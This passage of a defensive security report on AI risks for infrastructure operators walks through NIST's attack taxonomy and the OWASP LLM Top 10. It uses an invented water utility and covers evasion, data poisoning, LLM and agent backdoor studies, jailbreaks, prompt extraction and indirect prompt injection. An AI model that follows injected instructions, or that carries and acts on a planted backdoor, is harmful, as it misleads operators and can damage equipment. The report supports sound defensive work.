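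This is stronger evidence about attackers' abilities than about the risk of deploying AI. Recognising an industrial gateway used to take some specialist knowledge, and an attacker who lacked it might have overlooked the server. The attack still depended on a guessable password. Gambit Security, the firm that uncovered the campaign, also found that the attackers had broken into several of the victims by hand, so AI was not essential to all of it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the case in a database of AI incidents. Someone who searches that database for "AI" and "water" could easily conclude that a water utility's AI had been hacked.

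### How intruders get into infrastructure

There appear to be very few, if any, publicly confirmed attacks on AI systems inside an operator's OT. The serious intrusions that US agencies described in 2026 began instead with industrial controllers that anyone could reach from the internet.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other government bodies, reports that attackers linked to Iran have disrupted PLCs at US organisations, including local governments, water systems and energy companies, since at least March 2026. The attackers connected to badly configured PLCs over the internet, using the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the files that tell each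 controller what to do, then altered or deleted parts of them. They also falsified the data on operators' screens.

At one site, the attackers loaded a new file that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Other changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted the victims' operations and caused financial losses. These attacks did not require the attackers or the victims to use AI. An earlier campaign by an Iranian group, beginning in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices in a similar way.

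These attacks would still matter to a plant that uses AI, because readings falsified at the controller would also mislead a predictive model that relies on them. An operator who sees the model and the screen agree has more reason to believe both, so the AI could make the intrusion harder to notice even though it did not let the intruder in.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory the National Security Agency issued with four other agencies in August, also warns that attackers are using AI. They use it to write scripts that pose as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. The attackers find their targets with internet scanning services and exploit outdated software and missing or default passwords. Their targets include controllers that perform safety functions.

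The agencies believe AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools, but they do not report that the attackers have caused damage with them. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, the activity has mainly been reconnaissance and testing. The Iranian campaign, which used ordinary programming software, has caused more confirmed harm.

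Attackers have many potential targets. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that an average of 138,000 industrial hosts were exposed to the internet in early 2026, and that roughly 70% of exposed industrial devices have been on consumer and mobile networks for the past two and a half years. A device on a mobile network, such as a controller at a remote pumping station with its own modem, may not appear in a scan of the company's main network. The NSA and its partners warn that owners who rely on outside firms for remote access may not realise their equipment is exposed.

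These incidents show that a utility with a limited budget should take its controllers off the public internet and replace default passwords before it builds elaborate defences for an AI system not yet connected to anything important. Attacks using these weaknesses have already disrupted plants, and AI-assisted attackers look for the same ones. The order is different for a utility about to give an AI agent access to its controllers, because the agent would create a new route to equipment the utility may have just disconnected, and the earlier fixes would not protect that route.

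### Why a short list of cases proves little

Some attacks through deployed AI have probably gone unnoticed. A successful prompt injection can look like normal use, since the assistant reads files it is allowed to read and sends output through a channel it is allowed to use. The Drift attacker deleted the record of some searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, so investigators could reconstruct what had happened. They would have much less evidence if an AI product kept poor logs. How reassuring it is to find "no evidence of exploitation", as in the case of EchoLeak, therefore depends on the quality of the logs that were checked.

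Victims may also stay quiet out of embarrassment, on legal advice or for fear of inviting another attack. The Siemens advisory encourages US organisations to report suspicious activity, and notes that some energy companies must report incidents to the Department of Energy. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. There is also no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they change, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026).

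Other incentives encourage publicity. Researchers build reputations by finding flaws in famous products, and security companies win customers by publicising incidents. A harmless flaw in Copilot may therefore get more attention than a damaging theft from a small firm's chatbot. The public record probably includes too few real attacks and gives too much weight to impressive demonstrations.

Even if every attack were reported, a year with none would only limit how high the attack rate could be. Suppose 100 plants each run an AI system in their OT for a year, and no attacks on these systems are reported. If each plant independently has a probability *p* of suffering an attack that year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. By the usual statistical standard, a clean year is therefore compatible with an attack rate of up to about 3% a year. If only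 one attack in five becomes public, the limit rises to about 15%, which would be alarming for a water supply.

The real calculation would be harder because the number of such plants is unknown, and 100 is a guess. Plants that share a model provider are also not independent, so a year without incidents at them is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Past incidents also come from systems that are now out of date. Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak, so counting it would overstate the danger of that route. But companies are giving newer agents more tools and freedom than Copilot had in early 2025, so old cases would understate the risk from those agents. It isn't clear which effect is larger. OWASP's contributors evidently decided not to wait for more incidents before ranking prompt injection first in their 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite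 Limited Incidents* reports that recorded cases are few.

That judgement is reasonable for office assistants, where EchoLeak and the Grok theft show that the attack works on real products. For AI inside OT, it rests on analogy. The same kinds of model would read the same kinds of text, and there is no obvious reason they would resist injection better in a pumping station than in an office. But a plant may have mechanical limits, independent alarms and staff who can take over by hand, and any of these could stop an injected instruction from causing physical damage. Incident records don't yet show how often these safeguards would prevent damage.

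## Identifying attacks on models with NIST's taxonomy

Security teams can't learn everything they should prepare for from the few recorded attacks on AI systems. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* helps by classifying attacks that researchers have demonstrated, many of them only in laboratories. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leave ordinary intrusions to older taxonomies. Their taxonomy covers EchoLeak, because it was an indirect prompt injection, but not the misuse of Drift's stolen tokens, even though Drift was an AI product. A team that works only from this taxonomy will miss attacks like the one involving Drift.

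### How NIST classifies an attack

NIST classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive or generative AI, and the stage is either training, when the model learns, or deployment, when people use it. The attacker's goal is to damage availability, integrity or privacy, and "privacy" here includes secrets about the model itself, such as its weights. For generative AI, NIST adds the goal of misuse, which means getting around restrictions the system's owner has set.

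Capabilities are what the attacker can control. In predictive AI, this may be the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives once deployed. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers. In generative AI, an attacker may also control resources the model will read, such as documents and web pages.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including how it was built. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but testers use white-box attacks to see how a system would perform in the worst case. An operator who deploys a model with public weights should assume something close to the worst case, because anyone can download the same model.

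Suppose someone alters the invented utility's pump readings to hide a failing bearing. In NIST's taxonomy, this is an integrity attack on a deployed predictive AI model by someone who controls its inputs. How much the attacker knows about the model depends on how well the pump vendor has kept it secret.

NIST also numbers the attack classes, so that two teams can check they mean the same one. Evasion is NISTAML.022, for example, and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. The 2025 edition added an index of these numbers, but the index omits two that appear in the body, .016 and .017, which cover ways of using indirect prompt injection to make a system unavailable. On its web page for the report, NIST also acknowledges an error on the page where the index begins.

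SP 2400-102e2026, the November 2026 draft successor to the 2025 edition, keeps the same general arrangement. According to NIST, its main addition is an index of attacks on agents, separate from the general one. The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, does not number attacks on them separately, and says that security research on them is at an early stage. A team using that edition to secure an agent has to combine entries written for generative AI in general, such as .015 for the injected instruction and .039 for the data it leaks. The new index should let the team cite an attack on an agent directly. NIST may still change the draft, so anyone who uses a number in a contract or test report should also name the edition.

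### Evasion

An evasion attack often needs only a slight change to the input. Let *f* be the model, *x* the original input, *d* the change and *e* the largest change the attacker can make, perhaps because a bigger one would attract attention. The attacker looks for a *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

where ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change. Researchers measure size in several ways. The example below uses the largest change to any single reading.

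Suppose the utility's pump model takes three readings, each on a scale from 0 (normal) to 10 (the worst on record). It multiplies vibration by 0.5, temperature by 0.3 and pressure fluctuation by 0.2, adds the results and raises an alarm at 5 or more. A failing bearing produces readings of 6, 5 and 4.5, so the score is 3 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 and the alarm sounds. Now suppose an attacker can lower every reading by *e* = 0.5, which an operator would probably not notice. The score drops by 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, to 4.9, and the alarm does not sound.

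If the attacker could alter only the vibration reading, the score would drop by 0.25, to 5.15, and the alarm would still sound. The utility would therefore get some protection from sending its three sensor readings over separate routes, because an intruder on one route couldn't alter them all.

Real detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but attackers have efficient ways to search for *d*. A white-box attacker calculates how strongly each input affects the output, then changes the inputs in the direction that best shifts the output toward the result they want, often in many small steps. A black-box attacker can estimate these effects by querying the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model and find a change that fools it, because such changes often fool the target too.

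Physical equipment makes it harder to find inputs that fool a model. Researchers who attacked detectors of malicious network traffic found that methods developed for images produced impossible data, because the parts of a network record have to agree with each other. Pump readings have to agree too, so if the pressure falls while the flow and motor speed stay the same, an engineer or a simple consistency check may notice.

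Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. In one study that NIST cites, a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. The utility should probably test crude tampering first, such as replaying yesterday's sensor readings.

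The utility could defeat the attack in the example by lowering the alarm threshold from 5 to 4.5. No change of up to 0.5 per reading could then hide a pump with a true score of 5 or more. But every healthy pump that scored between 4.5 and 5 would set off a false alarm, and operators who get many false alarms learn to ignore them. NIST's three most promising defences carry costs of a similar kind:

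- Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data, and generating the altered inputs is expensive. NIST gives no typical figure for the lost accuracy, so a buyer should ask the vendor to measure it on the plant's own readings.
- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. It can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer, but only for some inputs, and it also costs accuracy.
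- Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's answer holds for every change within a limit. The computing cost is high, and the method doesn't scale well to large models.

Researchers have bypassed many other defences, including 10 methods for detecting altered inputs in one study and 13 assorted defences in another. A vendor's claim that its model resists evasion is therefore unreliable unless testers who knew about the defence tried to get around it. They should also test the version that the utility will run, because vendors often compress models to fit on small devices, and the loss of numerical precision can make a model easier to fool.

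### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens during training. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while targeted poisoning changes its answers for a few chosen inputs. Both are hard because the attacker needs some control over training, but attackers can get it when a model keeps learning from new data. Attackers once sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to classify malicious messages as harmless.

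The pump model has the same weakness. Normal readings drift as equipment wears, so vendors often retrain detectors on data collected during operation. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on industrial control systems in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, without needing access to the model itself. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses a real attack.

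General loss of quality usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. The utility could test every retrained model against a fixed set of trusted records of past failures, though this would miss a poisoned detector whose blind spot the records don't cover. Developers can also filter out suspicious training examples, or train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote. Filtering works worst against a careful attacker who has poisoned only a little of the data. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and the defenses it suggests include ordinary measures, such as controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from.

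A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. The attacker puts the trigger into some training examples together with the desired output, and the model learns to connect them. A poisoned model that monitors a pump might work normally until a particular brief pattern appears in the pressure readings, and then report that the pump is healthy even if it isn't. An accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor, since the test data don't contain the trigger. For predictive AI, the attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to supply the trigger.

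Defenders can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger or inspect the finished model for signs of tampering, then repair the model by retraining it or removing parts of the network. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers and fixed triggers, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and the methods may fail against a trigger that varies. One general method trains another model to recognise backdoored ones, but it needs thousands of example models, far more than a utility could train.

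An attacker can also poison the model directly, without altering its training data. This is a particular concern in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their data. If a pump vendor trained its model this way across 50 utilities, an intruder at one utility could send a malicious update that affected the other 49. The server can discard updates that look unusual, but a determined attacker can design one that looks ordinary.

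### How many poisoned documents are enough?

LLM developers train on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison because they need more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with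 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

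These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any planted during initial training would survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that backdoors can survive post-training in agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data and then trained the agents further on clean data. A trigger could still make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion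 and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. When the trigger was an unusual string that the attacker would have to plant, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who tested only their abilities would not have found the backdoor.

For the 92.7% figure, Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach that figure. The attacker also had around 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to work with, compared with 420,000 in the 2025 study. Some attacks still succeeded when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

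Backdoors with more complicated behaviour seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a backdoor in how a 4-billion-parameter model uses tools. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But when they outnumbered the clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch.

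The effect of model size is less clear. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison made models favour one answer over another, without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. This is the opposite of the trend in the agents, perhaps because a mild preference is easier to train away than a response to a rare trigger. The poisoned share of the training data does seem to matter when the damage is general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the loss of quality on clean text grows with this share, roughly as a power law.

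The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence that a large dataset offers little protection by itself, but it isn't a threshold for every attack. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have.

A utility that rents an LLM can't inspect the original training data, so it has to limit what a backdoored model could do. It has more control over its own fine-tuning. A contractor who types one malicious note into the work orders would probably achieve little, but a compromised supplier account that files 1,000 of them is more serious. The utility should therefore count how many training examples come from each outside source and calculate what share they make up.

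### Privacy attacks and differential privacy

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so a simple attack measures the model's error on the record and guesses that the record was included if the error is below a threshold. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, such as a patient's diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a rare disease. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training records or estimate facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of people in it with a certain characteristic.

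In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to learn about the model or build an imitation. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, but a rough one can be useful. An attacker with a rough copy of the pump model could search it in private for changes that hide a failing bearing, then use them on the original. Owners can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

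Differential privacy is the strongest defence against membership inference and reconstruction. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

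If ε and δ are close to zero, the two datasets produce almost the same range of models, so an attacker who studies the finished model can hardly tell whether the training data included the record. NIST describes δ as the probability of an accidental leak. Developers usually provide the guarantee by limiting the influence of each training example and adding random noise.

The inequality also limits the success of membership inference. If we ignore δ and the attacker starts with even odds, the chance of a correct guess is at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)), which is about 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, for which the limit is above 99.9999%. The formula alone guarantees almost no protection at that level, though real attackers may be far less accurate than the limit allows. NIST therefore recommends testing the actual leakage as well, for example by adding recognisable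 fake records to the training data and checking whether an attacker can detect them.

More noise gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. A developer also has to decide what counts as one record. Suppose the invented utility trained a model on household water use with ε = 0.1 for each daily reading. A household contributes 365 readings a year, so the guarantee for the whole household could weaken to ε = 36.5. Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. The pump model's data describe machines, so the added privacy probably wouldn't justify the lost accuracy.

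### Why LLMs follow the wrong instructions

Attacks on predictive models mostly involve data. Attackers can also target an LLM by giving it instructions, because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data.

Developers use markers to show where their instructions end and other text begins, but the model processes the markers as part of the same text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but nothing in how it computes its answer prevents it from following instructions in the other text.

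NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. LLMs have no equivalent, and a strict separation would also make them less useful, because an engineer who asks the assistant to work through the steps in a manual wants it to treat those steps as instructions.

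In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets around restrictions on the model's output. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between two things the model was trained to do, such as follow the user's instructions and refuse harmful requests. Others use a form of text that the model can interpret but its safety training didn't cover. NIST listed Morse code as an example more than a year before the Grok theft. Attackers can also use one model to automatically write and improve attacks on another.

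Direct attacks can also extract information. In one study, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the developers' hidden instructions for certain models and datasets. Developers should therefore never put passwords or other secrets in those instructions.

| Mitigation for direct attacks | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Train the model to resist attacks | Leading models remain vulnerable |
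| Mark user text clearly in the prompt | The model may still follow it |
| Use another model to detect harmful inputs and outputs | Both models may miss the same attack |
| Reword the input before the model reads it | Extra expense, and possibly worse answers |
| Combine answers to several altered versions of a prompt | Several times the computing cost, and possibly worse answers |
| Limit queries, monitor use and ban abusers | Can hinder legitimate users, and may act only after an attack |

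### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never uses the system, and the user is often the victim. An email to the invented utility might instruct the assistant to summarise a safety notice incorrectly, stop using its search tool, reveal other messages or start a long, pointless task before answering. If the assistant could send email, the message could also instruct it to forward the same attack to every contact, making the message a worm.

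Attackers can also hide the instructions from people by putting them in a part of a document that the reader doesn't see, or by using a short instruction that sends the model to another page for the rest. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single malicious document in a RAG system's collection caused several kinds of harmful output.

The mitigations overlap with those for direct attacks. Developers can train models to give some sources priority over others, mark outside text as untrusted or filter instructions out of it. Filters, like the model, have difficulty separating an attacker's instructions from legitimate ones, such as those in a repair manual. NIST says that current methods don't give full protection. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating.

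NIST therefore suggests that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed wherever a model reads untrusted text. They can give different models different permissions, or let a model handle outside data only through a narrow, well-defined interface. For instance, one model could read suppliers' emails and pass only a part number, a quantity and a delivery date to the assistant that has tools, which would never see the emails themselves. Software would check that the quantity was a number and that the part existed. An attacker could still falsify the delivery date but could not fit an instruction into these fields. This would be less convenient for the utility, because the assistant could no longer respond to anything unusual in an email.

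### Choosing which attack classes apply

A team can use the inventory and data-flow map to choose the relevant classes in four steps:

1. List every model separately and note whether it is predictive or generative.
2. For each model, write down what an outsider or a dishonest insider could control, and find the matching attack classes. The table below does this for the invented utility.
3. Decide what the attacker could know. If the weights are public, assume a white-box attacker. If the vendor sells the same model to anyone, assume the attacker can buy a copy to practise on.
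4. Write one sentence on the worst likely result of each attack, and set aside any class whose worst result is trivial.

| What the attacker could control | Attack classes, with 2025 NISTAML numbers | Maintenance assistant | Pump model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning (.013), backdoor (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) | Public web text, and contractors' notes if the utility fine-tunes the model | Plant readings, if the vendor retrains on them |
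| The model itself | Supply chain model poisoning (.051) | Through the model provider | Through the pump vendor |
| Inputs to a predictive model | Evasion (.022) | Does not apply | Through the sensors or the plant database |
| Queries to a predictive model | Black-box evasion (.025), model extraction (.031), membership inference (.033) | Does not apply | Only if the vendor lets outsiders send queries |
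| Queries to a generative model | Direct prompting (.018), prompt extraction (.035), data extraction (.038) | Staff, or anyone with a stolen staff login | Does not apply |
| Documents and messages the model reads | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Anyone who can email the utility or write in a work order | Does not apply, because the model reads only numbers |

In the fourth step, the utility could set aside membership inference for the pump model, since it matters little whether a vibration reading was in the training data. The utility should keep evasion, because at worst it could let a pump fail without warning. For the assistant, indirect prompt injection deserves the most attention, because anyone with an email account can attempt it. The team should repeat the exercise whenever an entry in the table changes, for example when the pump vendor starts retraining its model on plant readings.

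## Ranking application risks with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

NIST's taxonomy shows a team which attacks are possible but not which to deal with first. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks. The current edition, published on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026), covers the whole application, so it includes failures that need no attacker, such as a wrong answer that somebody acts on.

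The list covers LLMs that are one component of an application. For models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and have effects elsewhere, OWASP refers readers to a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Both lists apply to the invented utility's maintenance assistant, because it answers questions and opens work orders. Neither is meant for systems like the pump model, which isn't an LLM.

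### What moved since 2025

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Now includes instructions hidden in images and audio |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Vote and incident data agree |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Vote and data both point to damage from agents |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Now includes model files that are not what they claim to be |
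| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Now includes fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Now centres on cost as well as outages |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Incident data pulled it up |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Broader version of System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Little change |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Fell furthest, though its scope grew |

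Four entries fell one place, mostly because others moved above them. The fall of Improper Output Handling is harder to explain. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it became more urgent. That is plausible for Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, but hidden context and vector weaknesses also moved above it, and there is little sign that either has surged. Perhaps voters see output handling as a familiar problem with known solutions.

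### The ten entries

Prompt injection ranks first in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. A photograph attached to an inspection report could contain text that tells the utility's assistant to open a false work order. If the assistant saves that text to its memory or document index, the instruction can also affect later sessions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the main defence is to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

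Sensitive information disclosure means that confidential data reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. Users often supply the data, by typing in a password or a customer's details that the system later reveals to someone else. Data can leak through the system's final answer, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing, lists other routes from OWASP's entry, including logs, retrieved passages, the model's written reasoning and the requests it sends to tools. Response time can also reveal information, because if a provider stores recently processed text for reuse, an unusually fast response suggests that somebody else has just submitted the same text.

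Suppose an engineer asks how to reset a door alarm at a pumping station. The assistant fetches a page that contains the alarm code and leaves the code out of its answer. But the application logs the whole page, and the utility sends its logs to an outside monitoring company. Checking only the answers would miss this leak. The main defence is to apply the same rules to every channel, including logs, as to the answer, and to give the model only the data the task needs. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that OWASP now judges severity by what a recipient could learn, even if the leaked data don't look like ordinary text.

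Excessive agency, ranked third, means an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. Citadelo's example is a tool that summarises email but can also send it. An attacker who manipulates the model could send messages, possibly in any user's name and without anyone confirming them. The main defence is to remove the tools, permissions and freedom to act that the application doesn't need.

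Supply chain risks come from models, data and software made by others. The utility might download an adapter, a small file that modifies a model, from a page that credits a respected developer. The page doesn't prove that the file came from that developer, so the main defence is to check digital signatures and file hashes (short codes that change if a file changes).

Data and model poisoning comes next. OWASP's entry covers any stage where a system takes in data, including the documents a RAG system retrieves. A contractor could plant false repair notes that the assistant later treats as fact. The main defence is to control and record who can add data.

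Unbounded consumption means that use of the model has no effective limit. An attacker who sends enormous numbers of queries can make the service unavailable, run up the operator's bill or copy the model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new edition emphasises cost asymmetry, where the attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. Models that reason at length before answering worsen the asymmetry, as do agents that turn one request into many.

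Suppose the utility opens a chatbot to customers, limits it to 60 requests a minute and pays $10 per million tokens. An ordinary question uses 2,000 tokens and costs two cents. An attacker finds a question that triggers long reasoning and repeated searches, which use 200,000 tokens and cost $2. By sending it 60 times a minute, the attacker stays within the limit and costs the utility $120 a minute, or $172,800 a day.

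OWASP therefore recommends limits on tokens and spending, and circuit breakers that stop an agent caught in a loop. But a spending cap can itself cause an outage. With a cap of $500 a day, the same attacker would use up the budget in just over four minutes and leave every other customer without the chatbot. Each user therefore also needs a separate budget, as security researcher Eilon Cohen recommends in ReversingLabs' article.

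Misinformation, ranked seventh, is output that is wrong or unsupported but believable enough to influence a person or another program. It can occur without an attacker. For example, an engineer might ask an assistant for the bearing clearance on a pump whose manual is missing from the index. The assistant puts the figure for a similar pump in a work order, and a mechanic follows it with no way to tell that it was a guess.

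The main defence is to base answers on current, authoritative sources and to separate making a claim from acting on it. Citadelo calls this separation the "claim-check-act" pattern. The assistant proposes a clearance, ordinary software looks it up in the utility's approved parts database, and the clearance goes into the work order only if it matches. This works well for part numbers and clearances but much less well for diagnosing why a pump is vibrating, because no database contains the answer.

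Hidden context exposure is the new name for system prompt leakage. Hidden context is everything the application gives the model that users aren't meant to see, including the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved policies and rules for handling requests. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* notes that an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat this material, or may reconstruct it from the model's behaviour.

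The harm from leaked instructions depends on what they contain. An attacker gains little from learning that the assistant is supposed to be polite. But if the instructions allow orders for parts under $500 without approval, a dishonest contractor who discovers this can request ten orders of $490. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover hidden context, and therefore to keep passwords out of it and not rely on it alone to enforce rules. The utility should enforce the limit in the ordering software, which can add up the contractor's orders for the day, so that knowing the rule doesn't help the contractor get around it.

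Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the search behind most RAG systems. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and the system finds relevant passages by looking for similar lists. If the firm that built the assistant keeps several utilities' documents in one index, a question from one customer could retrieve another's plant diagrams. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't help, because the question contains no malicious instruction. The main defence is to check permissions during retrieval, before any text reaches the model.

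Improper output handling means that other software uses the model's output without checking it properly. Suppose the utility displays the assistant's summaries on a web page. If a contractor's note leads the model to include program code in a summary, a page that doesn't filter out code may run it in a supervisor's browser. A summary can also contain an image link with confidential data in its address. When the page automatically loads the image, it sends the data to whoever owns that address.

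Developers can prevent much of this with methods they already use for text typed by strangers. They can display the model's output as plain text, keep it out of database commands and block automatic loading from unknown sites. These methods are needed even when the model's answers are accurate, because an accurate summary can still contain text that is dangerous to the program displaying it. The 2026 entry also covers coding assistants' insecure code, which may reach a live system without careful review.

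### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, a co-founder of the GenAI Security Project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which contained enough detail. The ranking gives the vote a weight of 75% and the incident data 25%.

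An illustration with invented scores, both running from 0 to 1, shows how much the vote dominates:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Suppose practitioners give one risk the maximum vote of 1.0, but it rarely appears in the records and has an incident score of 0.1. Its total is 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775. A second risk has a vote of 0.3 and an incident score of 0.9, so its total is 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45. The first risk ranks higher even though the second has nine times its incident score. With equal weights, the totals would be 0.55 and 0.6, and the second risk would rank higher.

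Under this formula, the incident data can change a score by at most 0.25, so they can't reverse the order of two risks whose votes differ by more than one third.

The project's leaders chose the weights so that one noisy year of data couldn't outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. This is reasonable, since the data have serious weaknesses. A vulnerability database lists flaws, many of which never lead to an attack. A raw count also treats a minor bug the same as a major theft. And 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, lacked enough detail to be classified. If they tend to involve particular risks, the count understates those risks.

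A public dataset of similar size, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has 7,725 records, though nothing confirms that OWASP used it. It uses "incident" broadly, to include breaches, published vulnerabilities, and attacks that researchers only demonstrated. According to its documentation, each attack type tested by one well-known scanning tool gets its own entry. The dataset is good for finding examples, but its totals depend heavily on what its maintainers chose to include.

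### Does good defence explain the low count for prompt injection?

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", where teams work so hard to stop injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti, which sells application security testing, goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

This explanation is probably partly true. Microsoft had built several safeguards into Copilot, and EchoLeak worked only because it got past all of them. Simpler attacks presumably failed, and no database recorded them. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with Wilson's own view that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, any effect of defences must come mainly from limits around the model.

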